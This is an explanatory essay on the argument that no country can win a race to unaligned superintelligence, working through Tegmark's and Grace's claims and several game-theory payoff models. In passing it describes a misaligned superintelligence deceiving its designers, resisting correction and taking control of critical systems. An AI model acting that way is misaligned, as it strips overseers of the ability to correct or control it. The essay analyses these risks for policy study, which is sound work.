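# The argument that no country can win a race to unaligned superintelligence

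## What the suicide-race argument claims

The suicide-race argument is that a country acts against its own interest if it joins the race to build superintelligence, because even the winner would lose control of what it built. Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the main competitors are the United States and China. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, has made this argument in essays, interviews and policy statements since 2023. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had reached a similar position a few months earlier using simple game-theory models.

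The argument depends on alignment, which means giving a system goals that serve human interests and making sure it keeps them as it grows more capable. An unaligned system pursues goals that its builders did not intend and cannot correct. From here on, "doom" means that humanity permanently loses control to an unaligned superintelligence, possibly by going extinct. Doom is equally bad for every country.

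Much of Tegmark's writing is about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, but Tegmark treats the two races as one because AI research is itself a cognitive task. A system that matched human researchers could design a better system, which could design a better one still, a loop that I. J. Good described in the 1960s. If the loop runs fast, losing control of AGI and losing control of superintelligence are effectively the same. If it runs slowly, a country might have a controllable AGI for years, and the argument would apply only to the later step from AGI to superintelligence.

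### The case for building first

People who favour racing mostly argue that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it should be their own side. Tegmark has attributed this view to one camp within the AI safety community, whose members want their own in-group, such as their company, to build it first. In Washington, the in-group is the United States and the rival is China.

*The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), an essay for TIME magazine, defended a proposed six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. The loudest objection Tegmark heard was "But China!", and he gave two answers. The first was that six months would not change the outcome of a geopolitical contest. The second was that people had misunderstood the contest, which was "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'", meaning the machine.

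Eighteen months later, in *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) responded to a strategy from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI and uses it to get rivals to accept its terms. Tegmark distinguished an arms race, which leaves the winner ahead of the loser, from a suicide race, in which "both parties lose massively" as soon as one of them finishes. He also expected an American sprint to prompt a Chinese one, with both sides cutting corners on safety to keep up.

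A month after that, a US commission on economic and security relations with China recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called this a suicide race as well, and argued that it could threaten the national security the commission wanted to protect. An uncontrollable system built by the United States might end up in charge of the financial and nuclear systems that keep the country secure.

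Tegmark objects to only some competition in AI. In late 2025 he debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan, on Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Superintelligence*. He told Ball that people keep conflating two races. The first is for economic, technological and military dominance, and a country wins it by building powerful tools that it can control. He uses the word "suicide" only for the second, which is the race to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control.

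The two races are hard to tell apart in practice. *The Hopium Wars* uses "tool AI" for any system that people can control and put to a particular purpose, and readers objected that "build tool AI" then amounts to "build AI safely". One asked whether o1, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, would count as tool AI. In the same exchange, Tegmark argued that companies should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of control before releasing a system. A regulator could apply that rule at home, but a government watching its rival's data centres from outside would still have trouble telling which race the rival was running.

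Grace named a game "the suicide race" in December 2022, four months before Tegmark's essay. No earlier dated use of the phrase has been found, though Grace may not have coined it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes an escape for racers who realise they are in "a suicide race rather than a winnable one", but the essay has apparently been revised since, so that line may have been added later. By September 2026 the idea had appeared in the opinion pages of a regional American newspaper, in the Bangor Daily News' *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026).

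The term "suicide region" sounds similar to "suicide race" but describes an almost opposite idea. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) starts from the theory of investment under uncertainty, which predicts that actors will wait when the stakes are this volatile, and observes that the US and China are accelerating instead. The Lowy Institute explains the suicide region as the zone where both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other getting it first even more. That fear gives a government a reason to race, whereas Tegmark claims that it has no reason to and would see this if it understood the payoffs.

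### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Some company or government could build superintelligence soon.
2. Under race conditions, nobody will learn to align it in time.
3. An unaligned superintelligence would harm its builder as much as the builder's rival.
4. So winning the race is not worth having.

Tegmark's argument requires only that AGI arrive before alignment is solved, whether or not that happens soon. *The Hopium Wars* cites forecasts of AGI by 2027 but calls the exact date irrelevant. The same reasoning would apply to a country that expected superintelligence in 2060 and a solution to alignment in 2070, though that country would have more time to act on it.

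In the debate, Ball objected that the word "superintelligence" is too nebulous to write into a ban. He guessed that by roughly 2030 a system would have largely solved mathematics and be better than any human at law and code, without posing the risks Tegmark worries about. If he is right, a system can be more capable than people without being beyond their control, and rapid progress in capability is little evidence about whether people will be able to control it.

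Most of the dispute is over the premise about alignment, which combines a claim about difficulty with a claim about haste. Tegmark illustrates the difficulty by comparing AI with flight. Engineers built aeroplanes long before anyone could build a mechanical bird, and he says they have likewise found it easier to build thinking machines than to understand how thinking works. He argues that current training mostly teaches language models not to *say* bad things, rather than not to *want* them. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid of language models, long-term memory and software tools, and research on controlling hybrids is very primitive. Eight months later, in *Max Tegmark on AI Superintelligence* (2025), he repeats that people are much closer to knowing how to build such systems than how to control them.

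Tegmark argues in his statement against the Manhattan Project idea that a competitive race leaves no opportunity to solve these problems. He also makes haste a condition in *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a clip of an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, where he is "very confident" that AGI's builders would lose control of it *if* it comes very soon and as a black box that nobody understands. Slower or more transparent development would weaken the premise that they would lose control, and Tegmark asks for more time.

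Some people inside the laboratories agree about the current situation. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as saying, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This is good evidence because Hubinger's employer is trying to build these systems, but it describes the situation in September 2026, while the premise is a forecast.

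*The Hopium Wars* also challenged its readers to produce a plan for aligning or controlling AGI. Several offered one or pointed to published sketches. Tegmark told one of them that the proposal contained no theorems, proofs or even quantitative bounds on the risk, and the reader replied that nobody needs formal proof to be highly confident. They disagreed about how much assurance is enough. Two people can read the same research and differ in how sure they are that alignment will not arrive in time.

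Tegmark's 2023 essay uses the West African black rhino to support the premise that the builder suffers too. Humans drove the rhino to extinction without hating it, because they were smarter and had other uses for its habitat and horns. A superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, harming people, including its builders, as a side effect. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an interview, gives an updated version in which robots decide to cover California with data centres and treat the residents who object as an obstacle.

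The builder might not be able to use the usual remedy of switching the system off and fixing it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a system with goals other than ours would have incentives to deceive its designers and resist correction. It adds that experts disagree on whether anyone would notice in time.

Tegmark argues from this shared loss that an AI company is lying if it claims to have a plan for alignment but keeps it secret for competitive reasons. A company that loses the race is far better off if the winner's system is aligned than if that system takes over the Earth, so it should want its rivals to have the plan. The inference is too quick, since a company confident of winning has less reason to share, but it does show how unusual the payoffs are.

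The last step, that winning is not worthwhile, follows outright only if disaster is certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to claiming certainty. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes them as saying that if anyone anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Tegmark's 2023 wording was "probably". If disaster is only probable, the winner might still gain something, so the size of that chance and the rival's actions matter.

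### Race games

In game theory, a payoff table lists what each player gets under every combination of choices. If two cafés are each deciding whether to open on Sundays, the table gives both cafés' takings for each of the four combinations. A choice is strictly dominant if it is better than the alternative whatever the other player does, and weakly dominant if it is never worse and sometimes better. Wearing a seat belt is weakly dominant, ignoring the inconvenience, because it makes no difference when other drivers are careful and helps when they aren't. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A game can have more than one equilibrium, such as everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right.

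Arguments about AI often refer to two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's better choice whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. At a concert, for example, each person sees better by standing, whether or not the others stand, but when everyone stands, the view is no better than when everyone sat. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and racing if the other races. Two neighbours in a dispute might both prefer to settle it without lawyers, but neither wants to be the only one without a lawyer. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models the superintelligence race as a trust dilemma. It notes that a prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both sides defect, while a trust dilemma has two, including one in which both sides cooperate.

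Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, used three games to show how the payoffs of racing depend on the danger. The first is an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs a player one unit, and a player who ends the round with more weapons than the other takes everything the other has, worth ten units. In "the suicide race", building still costs one unit, but if anyone builds, both players lose their ten. In "the safety-or-suicide race", if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, and otherwise the arms-race rules apply.

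| Game | Neither builds | You alone build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, building is strictly dominant because a country gets +9 instead of 0 if its rival abstains, and −1 instead of −10 if its rival builds. Both therefore build and get −1 when they could have had 0, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. In the suicide race, the dominant choice is to abstain. If the rival builds, a country loses ten units anyway and would lose one more by building, so the rival's project gives it no reason to start its own. With even odds of destruction, the race is an assurance game, in which each country does best by copying its rival, abstaining if the rival abstains (0 instead of −1) and building if the rival builds (−6 instead of −10).

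Grace acknowledges that the numbers are made up. They unrealistically treat human extinction as only ten times as bad as paying for a research programme. But only the probability of destruction changes from row to row, and as it rises, the best policy shifts from always building, to copying the rival, to never building. When Tegmark calls the race a suicide race, he is making a claim about which row matches the real world.

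Some of Grace's friends replied that if there is even a small chance of surviving, the other side will build anyway, and its values are somewhat worse, then racing is worth it, because the whole future is at stake in that small chance. Grace responded with a spreadsheet model in which two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. The player who puts more effort into capabilities is more likely to win, and each benefits from a fraction of the other's safety work. In one run, the best policy is to put everything into safety, even though the assumptions seem to favour racing. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. The rival puts all its effort into capabilities and has somewhat worse judgement, and committing fully to safety cuts your own chance of finishing first from 50% to zero.

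That result depends on the assumption that half of your safety work carries over to the rival, so although you lose the race, you bring the winner halfway to full safety. The answer could well be different if the rival ignored foreign research. Grace thinks the models are probably not very good and claims only that the right speed is far from obvious.

Grace's 2023 TIME article turned this into a list of questions one would have to answer before calling AI an arms race, such as how much a slower pace improves safety and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. It also compares the problem to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting might drown everybody, but that Bob, who is less careful, might sprint.

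Companies and governments are racing anyway, but their behaviour is much weaker evidence of the actual payoffs than of what they believe the payoffs to be. Many readers nonetheless take the racing as proof that the incentives favour it. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) uses two analogies to show why this doesn't follow. In the first, chess champions compete fiercely at chess in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers, which is a mistake however hard they play. In the second, cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, though nobody is sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city that sees its neighbour hauling in a horse learns little about what is inside its own.

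### Stopping together and stopping alone

"Nobody should race" can mean that each country should stop whatever its rivals do, or that all the countries able to build superintelligence should stop together, each on condition that the others do. People who use the suicide-race argument often switch between these meanings, and Grace's games show why the difference matters. In the suicide race, a country does best to stop even if its rival continues, so nobody needs a treaty. Grace compares this to the whole world not eating sand, which takes no agreement, only common knowledge that eating sand is a bad idea. In the safety-or-suicide race, stopping is worthwhile only if the other side stops too, because a country that stops alone while its rival builds gets −10, the worst outcome open to it.

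Tegmark has made statements that fit both. In 2023 he wrote of AI companies under commercial and geopolitical pressure that "no player can pause alone". In November 2024 he told Davies, in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, that he wanted the US and China each to set national safety standards for their own purposes rather than make agreements with each other. In Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, he expects the two governments to restrain their own companies and then push the rest of the world, including North Korea, into a moratorium treaty. These statements are consistent if companies need a government to restrain all of them at once, while a government can act without an agreement. But a government can do so only if it believes it is in Grace's second row, where doom is close to certain. *The Hopium Wars* borrows a line from the film *WarGames*,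 that the only winning move is not to play. One reader objected that there is "quite some difference" between that and agreement, which the reader considered the only winning move.

Tegmark argues that the Chinese leadership likes control and would never let a Chinese company build something that could overthrow it. He told Ball a story he had heard from Elon Musk, who warned Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country, and saw that they were dismayed. The public record since then is less encouraging. *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports Beijing's response to the American debate of that September. The response was only three sentences long and reveals little about what the leadership privately thinks, but a government that believed it was in a suicide race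 would have had little reason to issue it.

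## How probable misalignment must be before restraint pays

Grace's three games put the chance of destruction at zero, one half and one. Hardly anyone who argues about superintelligence believes any of those exact figures, so the probability at which the best policy changes matters more. A model with two countries and four quantities is enough to calculate it.

### Two countries, one choice each

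Each country chooses once whether to race or pause, without seeing the other's choice. With probability p, the first superintelligence built is unaligned and causes doom. Otherwise its builder keeps control of it, which counts as winning safely. W is what a country gains by winning safely, L is what it loses if its rival wins safely, and D is what it loses in doom. All three are positive numbers, measured from a status quo of zero.

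If both countries pause, neither builds superintelligence and each gets 0. If only one races, it is sure to finish first. It gains W with probability 1−p and loses D with probability p, so on average it gets (1−p)W − pD. The country that paused runs the same risk of doom and loses L if its rival's system is controllable, so on average it gets −(1−p)L − pD. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. If the system is controllable, the country that finishes first gains W and the other loses L, so on average each gets (1−p)(W−L)/2 − pD.

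Suppose a country is sure that its rival will pause. It gets 0 by pausing too and (1−p)W − pD by racing, so pausing is better when pD is larger than (1−p)W. Solving for p gives a threshold:

p* = W/(W+D)

When the probability of misalignment, p, is above the threshold p*, a country prefers to pause if its rival pauses. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good (D = W), 10% if doom is nine times as bad (D = 9W), and 1% if it is 99 times as bad (D = 99W). Likewise, a gambler who risks £9 to win £1 must win more than nine times in ten to come out ahead.

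The formula doesn't include L, the damage a rival's victory would do, because a rival that has paused isn't going to win. The claim that a Chinese superintelligence would be intolerable therefore gives the United States a reason to race only if China is racing.

When the rival is racing, the country gets −(1−p)L − pD if it pauses and (1−p)(W−L)/2 − pD if it races. The doom terms cancel, so racing is better by (1−p)(W+L)/2, which is positive for every p below 1, however large D is. The risk of doom is the same either way, but racing gives the country an even chance of being in charge if the system turns out to be controllable.

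The table below shows the payoffs when W and L are both 10 and D is 90, which puts p* at 10%.

| What happens | Payoff to one country | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | (1−p)W − pD | +5 | −10 | −40 | −90 |
| Only its rival races | −(1−p)L − pD | −14 | −26 | −50 | −90 |
| Both race | (1−p)(W−L)/2 − pD | −4.5 | −18 | −45 | −90 |

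At a 5% probability of misalignment, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (+5 instead of 0) or races (−4.5 instead of −14), but both do better if both pause (0 each) than if both race (−4.5 each). At 20% and 50%, it is an assurance game. Racing against a paused rival loses 10 units at 20% and 40 at 50%, so each country does better by pausing if its rival pauses, but racing is still better if its rival races. Pausing becomes weakly dominant only at 100%, because every country gets −90 if anyone builds and 0 if both pause.

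When misalignment is just short of certain, a country facing a racing rival does only slightly better by racing too. At 99%, it gets −89.1 by racing and −89.2 by pausing, so almost any cost of racing would make pausing the better choice. Grace's games include such a cost, since they are this same model with W, L and D all equal to 10 and a cost of one unit for building. That cost lowers the threshold against a paused rival from 50% to 45%, and it makes pausing strictly dominant once the risk passes 90%. Whether the real cost of racing matters this much depends on how large it is relative to W+L. If the prize is lasting control of the world, even a few trillion dollars of data centres may be small by comparison.

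### Where the model comes from and what it assumes

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Papenhausen, August 2026) presents this two-country model in response to people who keep treating the prisoner's dilemma as the obvious description of competition in AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the payoffs that this description assumes. A country gets four units for racing alone, three if both hold back, and nothing for holding back while the other races. The dispute is about the one extra unit a country gets for racing while the other holds back. In the model, this gain is (1−p)W − pD, where p is the probability of misalignment, W is the gain from racing alone if the AI is aligned, and D is the loss if it is misaligned. The gain turns negative when p exceeds p* = W/(W + D).

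Papenhausen assumes that W equals L, reasoning that each side would use its superintelligence to take something from the other. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Only the alignment of the first superintelligence matters, because it can defeat any later one or stop anyone from building another.

Changing the stakes or the odds leaves p* where it was, but it can make a country prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause when the risk is very low. Suppose L is only 5, while W stays at 10 and D at 90. Below a risk of about 2.7%, both countries prefer the race because its expected payoff is positive. Papenhausen calls this game Deadlock. A strong favourite can have this preference even when its rival does not. With W and L both at 10, a country that expects to win three races in four prefers a mutual race at any risk below about 5%, while its rival prefers a mutual pause. A government that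 thinks it is the favourite may therefore see no dilemma, and would want something in return for signing a treaty.

The assumption that only the winner's system matters is more important to the conclusion. If a loser's unaligned system could also cause doom, each extra racer would add to the risk, and pausing could be the better choice even against a racing rival.

Papenhausen was replying partly to Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash thinks building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. If one side secretly builds a decently aligned one, he argued, the other has no way to retaliate. He concluded that mutual restraint can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

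The 50% figure is right only for someone who thinks doom is about as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a ratio Papenhausen considers conservative, a 10% risk is enough to make restraint the better choice. Papenhausen also accepts the comparison between building superintelligence and firing nuclear missiles, but shows that it supports a different conclusion. In an illustrative nuclear game, a country that strikes first gets −2 because its victim retaliates, while refraining would have given it 0. If the enemy is going to strike anyway, the country gets −4 by striking and −5 by refraining, because striking destroys some of the missiles aimed at it. This is also an assurance game, and nobody has yet fired in the standoff it describes.

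Ash still has a point about secrecy. A rival that builds in secret is racing, and in the model, racing is the better response to a racing rival unless misalignment is certain. Papenhausen agrees that "the hard part is verification and assurance". Much of their apparent disagreement about payoffs is therefore about whether one government can find out what another is doing.

### RAND's version

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) returned to it there in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Their model differs from the two-country model in ways that matter.

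In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster pace with less effort spent on reducing risk. The country that develops AGI receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B as the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risk.

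A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1−x. The higher chance adds (0.5−x)(A−B) to its expected payoff, and accelerating subtracts c. Abraham and colleagues therefore find a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5−x)(A−B) is greater than c, and a coordination game with the structure of an assurance game when it is smaller.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the extra chance of winning is worth 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and an assurance game if c is 3.

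| What happens | Payoff when c = 1 | Payoff when c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

Against a rival at the baseline, a country gains 0.6 by accelerating when c is 1 and loses 1.4 when c is 3. Against an accelerating rival, it gains 1.6 by accelerating whatever the value of c, because it loses c either way. Restraint never becomes even weakly dominant here, because c is subtracted from the payoff without reducing the prize. In the two-country model, a higher p also makes it less likely that there will be a prize to win, so the advantage of racing shrinks to zero as p approaches 1.

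RAND's condition also depends on the loser's payoff, B, whereas the corresponding term, L, drops out of p*. If c is 1.8, for example, the race is an assurance game when second place is worth 2 but a prisoner's dilemma when it is worth only 0.5. The loser's payoff matters in RAND's model because restraint there means going more slowly, so somebody still wins and a country that holds back could still come second. Fear of losing stops being a reason to race only if restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. An agreement to stop therefore removes a motive for cheating that would remain under an agreement to slow down.

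Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications in the one-shot version of their game, and go on to study a repeated version. In the one-shot version, for example, the two countries always agree about the risks and benefits, and a single accelerating country causes all of c. They find that, in general, incentives will favour acceleration until governments agree that the danger outweighs the advantage of being first and can check on each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a later RAND analysis, begins with a harsher game in which the United States and China each do best by sabotaging the other. Most of the realistic features that Root adds, such as surprise weapons and preemptive strikes, make the rivalry worse. Adding existential and systemic risks is the change that could create conditions for cooperation.

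### When the rival is already racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models players who choose when to deploy AGI, where the first to do so takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally, so its harm cancels out when either one compares deploying now with waiting, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. A larger catastrophe therefore only widens the suicide region, where both sides race despite knowing the danger. Tan concludes that the size of the disaster doesn't matter against a racing rival, so making people more afraid of it won't end a race that has already started.

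In the two-country model, doubling D from 90 to 180 at a risk of 5% raises each country's expected loss from a mutual race from 4.5 units to 9. A country whose rival is racing still does better by 9.5 units if it races too, because its expected loss from a catastrophe is the same either way. The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal to a country whose rival has stopped, because doubling D lowers p*, the risk above which that country does better to stop as well, from 10% to about 5%.

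Tan says RAND's model covers the period before a race begins, when both sides can still choose, while Tan's own model takes the rival's acceleration as given. The two models therefore don't conflict, though they suggest different remedies. Before a race, it may be enough to persuade both governments that the risk is high. Once they are racing, at least one must come to expect the other to stop, or the prize must shrink. Tan proposes having the winner share its gains, which would reduce both W and L in the two-country model.

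A third group, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), argues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest even while its rival races. Two of the seven researchers work at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In the group's model, if a racing country wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A pausing country takes every precaution, which slows it down, but it can still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe.

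On their scale, a safe win is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −C, and a safe loss is worth 0 when the winner takes all. For two evenly matched countries, with little uncertainty about who would win, their formulas make pausing the best choice once C is above about 1.6 if the rival pauses, or about 8.9 if the rival races. A country that considers catastrophe ten times as bad as a safe win is good would therefore pause whatever its rival did.

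In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses keeps an 18% chance of winning. Pausing lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to a little over 12%, and if C is large enough, that reduction is worth more than the lost chance of victory. In the two-country model, a country that pauses leaves the race, so its rival wins for certain and the risk stays at p. Roussel and colleagues' result therefore applies to a country that develops the technology carefully, not to one that stops.

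A country gives up much less by being careful when it has a lead. If one country would win 73% of races in which both behaved the same way, the same formulas imply that it should pause against a racing rival once C passes about 4.3, while the country behind needs a C of more than 13. Roussel and colleagues call the resulting mismatch Subversion, in which the leader slows down out of fear of catastrophe and the laggard sees an opportunity to overtake.

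### What doom costs compared with what winning is worth

The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of D to W, which nobody has a way to measure. If the risk is 10%, a government that considers doom eight times as bad as winning is good has a threshold of 11% and is in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that considers doom ten times as bad has a threshold of 9% and is in an assurance game. Two governments could therefore agree on p and still be in different games.

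Realist scholars of international relations assume that states care above all about their own survival. The political scientist Nathan Sears has argued that this should make D enormous, because no state survives the end of humanity. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts this but points out that a state at the complete mercy of an enemy has also failed to survive as a state, so a strict realist considers conquest as bad as extinction.

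Suppose a government thinks being conquered would be as bad as extinction, and that it would gain as much by conquering as it would lose by being conquered. Then W, L and D are equal and p* is 50%, so the government would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone only if it thought doom more likely than not.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example with a much lower risk. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad would build, because building carries a 10% chance of the worst case and holding back carries a 20% chance.

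The example's result is more easily reversed than it seems. Suppose China's system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control, and ignore any benefit to the United States beyond avoiding disaster. If the United States builds, it faces a 10% chance of doom. If it holds back, it faces a 2% chance of doom and an 18% chance of domination. Holding back is then better if doom is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. Even a government that cares only about its own people could accept that ratio, if it thinks a conquered country, whose people are alive and might one day be free, is much better off than one whose people are all dead.

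The threshold also depends on whether a state wants to conquer or only fears being conquered. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes defensive realism, in which states seek security and have no particular wish to expand. A purely defensive state would have a large L and a small W, because a world without superintelligence already gives it most of what it wants. Its p* would be close to zero, and it would gladly pause alongside a rival it trusted, but it would still race against one it didn't. The threshold is high only for a state that values winning about as much as it fears losing, and Amodei's plan to use a lead in AI to make rivals accept terms is closer to that case.

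Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped run the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, thought extinction was worse than defeat. J. Robert Oppenheimer went to see him at a lake where they could talk in secret, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. The scientists working on the bomb had realised that the heat from a single bomb might make light atoms fuse and set off a runaway reaction in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air. Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take a chance on ending mankind.

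Someone who would rather accept certain defeat than a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction must consider extinction at least a thousand times as bad as defeat. If winning is about as good as defeat is bad, the threshold for restraint is then no more than about 0.1%. Compton named no odds in that remark, but the attitude implies a similar figure, and almost any admitted risk would then turn the race into an assurance game.

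Compton's recommendation, taken literally, was to show restraint against an enemy who might also have been building a bomb. In the two-country model, that is never the better choice when p is below 1. The recommendation makes sense if Germany might have won the war without ever setting off a nuclear explosion. Stopping would then have lowered the chance of doom but raised the chance of defeat.

The physicists never had to make that choice, because they could calculate p. Hans Bethe, who spent three years on the bomb, told a Senate committee that igniting the atmosphere or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Papenhausen compares this episode to the AI race. If the calculations had shown a serious risk of ignition, every country should have agreed not to build the bomb. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence, so people who disagree about the ratio of D to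 W can't set the disagreement aside by showing that p is negligible.

Some people put the threshold far above 50%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people already alive and compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. In his example, they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it were aligned, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching would then raise life expectancy if the risk of it immediately killing everyone were below 97%.

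In the terms used here, the gain W is 1,360 years and the loss D is the 40 years that people would have had anyway, so p* is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. This figure depends heavily on how much medicine would extend people's lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would give 20/60, or 33%. The figure also depends on leaving out people not yet born, who would add enormously to D. Bostrom says he chose this perspective deliberately, and notes that his earlier work, which counted future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

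A threshold of 97% does not amount to advice to race, because when Bostrom allows for safety research to reduce the risk over time, the best policy is often to wait. The wait is typically less than ten years, and longer if people care less about the distant future. The paper's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before fully deploying it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for speed, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

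People who count future generations don't always conclude that a tiny risk justifies restraint either. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. The paper describes this result as surprisingly easy to produce, and raises the concern that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept an even higher risk.

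The threshold can therefore depend on who decides. A commenter on Papenhausen's post suggested that W might be larger than D, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe, but at first thought this irrelevant because real leaders don't think in such terms. The commenter then reconsidered, because getting superintelligence soon could let a particular leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen doubted that government leaders take this into account, but thought that the heads of AI laboratories very well might. If so, a president and a laboratory's chief executive could agree that the risk is 20%, yet the president could want a treaty that the chief executive has personal reasons to oppose.

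## Whether the argument is dominance reasoning

Tegmark summarized the suicide-race argument at a Lisbon conference in 2024, saying "Whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control," according to Web Summit. If that is true of every winner, staying out looks like the dominant choice, and a country can make it without estimating any odds. One way to check is to list the ways the world could turn out and see whether staying out is at least as good as racing in all of them.

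There are two cases to compare, since either somebody solves alignment before the first superintelligence is finished or nobody does. The table gives one country's payoffs in the two-country model, with W and L at 10 and D at 90 as before.

| What happens | Alignment solved in time | Alignment not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0 on average (+10 or −10) | −90 |
| Only its rival races | −10 | −90 |
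| It races alone | +10 | −90 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the rival will race whatever happens, so that only the first two rows are possible. If alignment isn't solved, the country loses 90 whether it races or pauses. If alignment is solved, it loses 10 for certain by pausing, while racing gives it an even chance of gaining 10 instead. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so it is weakly dominant, which is the opposite of what the slogan seemed to show. Everyone loses in the right-hand column, but the loss is the same in both rows, so it gives the country no reason to prefer either.

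The result is different if the two countries choose together. When alignment isn't solved, each country gets 0 from a joint pause and −90 from a joint race. When it is solved, both options are worth 0 on average, so a joint pause appears to be at least as good in both columns. But a country that knew it would win would prefer the race. The tie also depends on W and L being equal. If L is 5, a joint race is worth 2.5 on average to each country when alignment is solved, and the countries give that up by pausing. If the winner shared the medical advances that Bostrom imagines, even the loser would come out ahead, and the countries would give up far more by pausing. In either case, neither joint choice dominates, and the better one depends on how likely alignment is to be solved.

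*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the consequences of a wrong decision for governments considering a treaty to halt superintelligence. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to extinction, while wrongly stopping could mean forgoing economic, scientific and medical benefits and falling behind any country that doesn't sign or comply. A country can fall behind only if another country continues, but it forgoes the benefits even if every government complies.

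### Near-certain doom and serious risk

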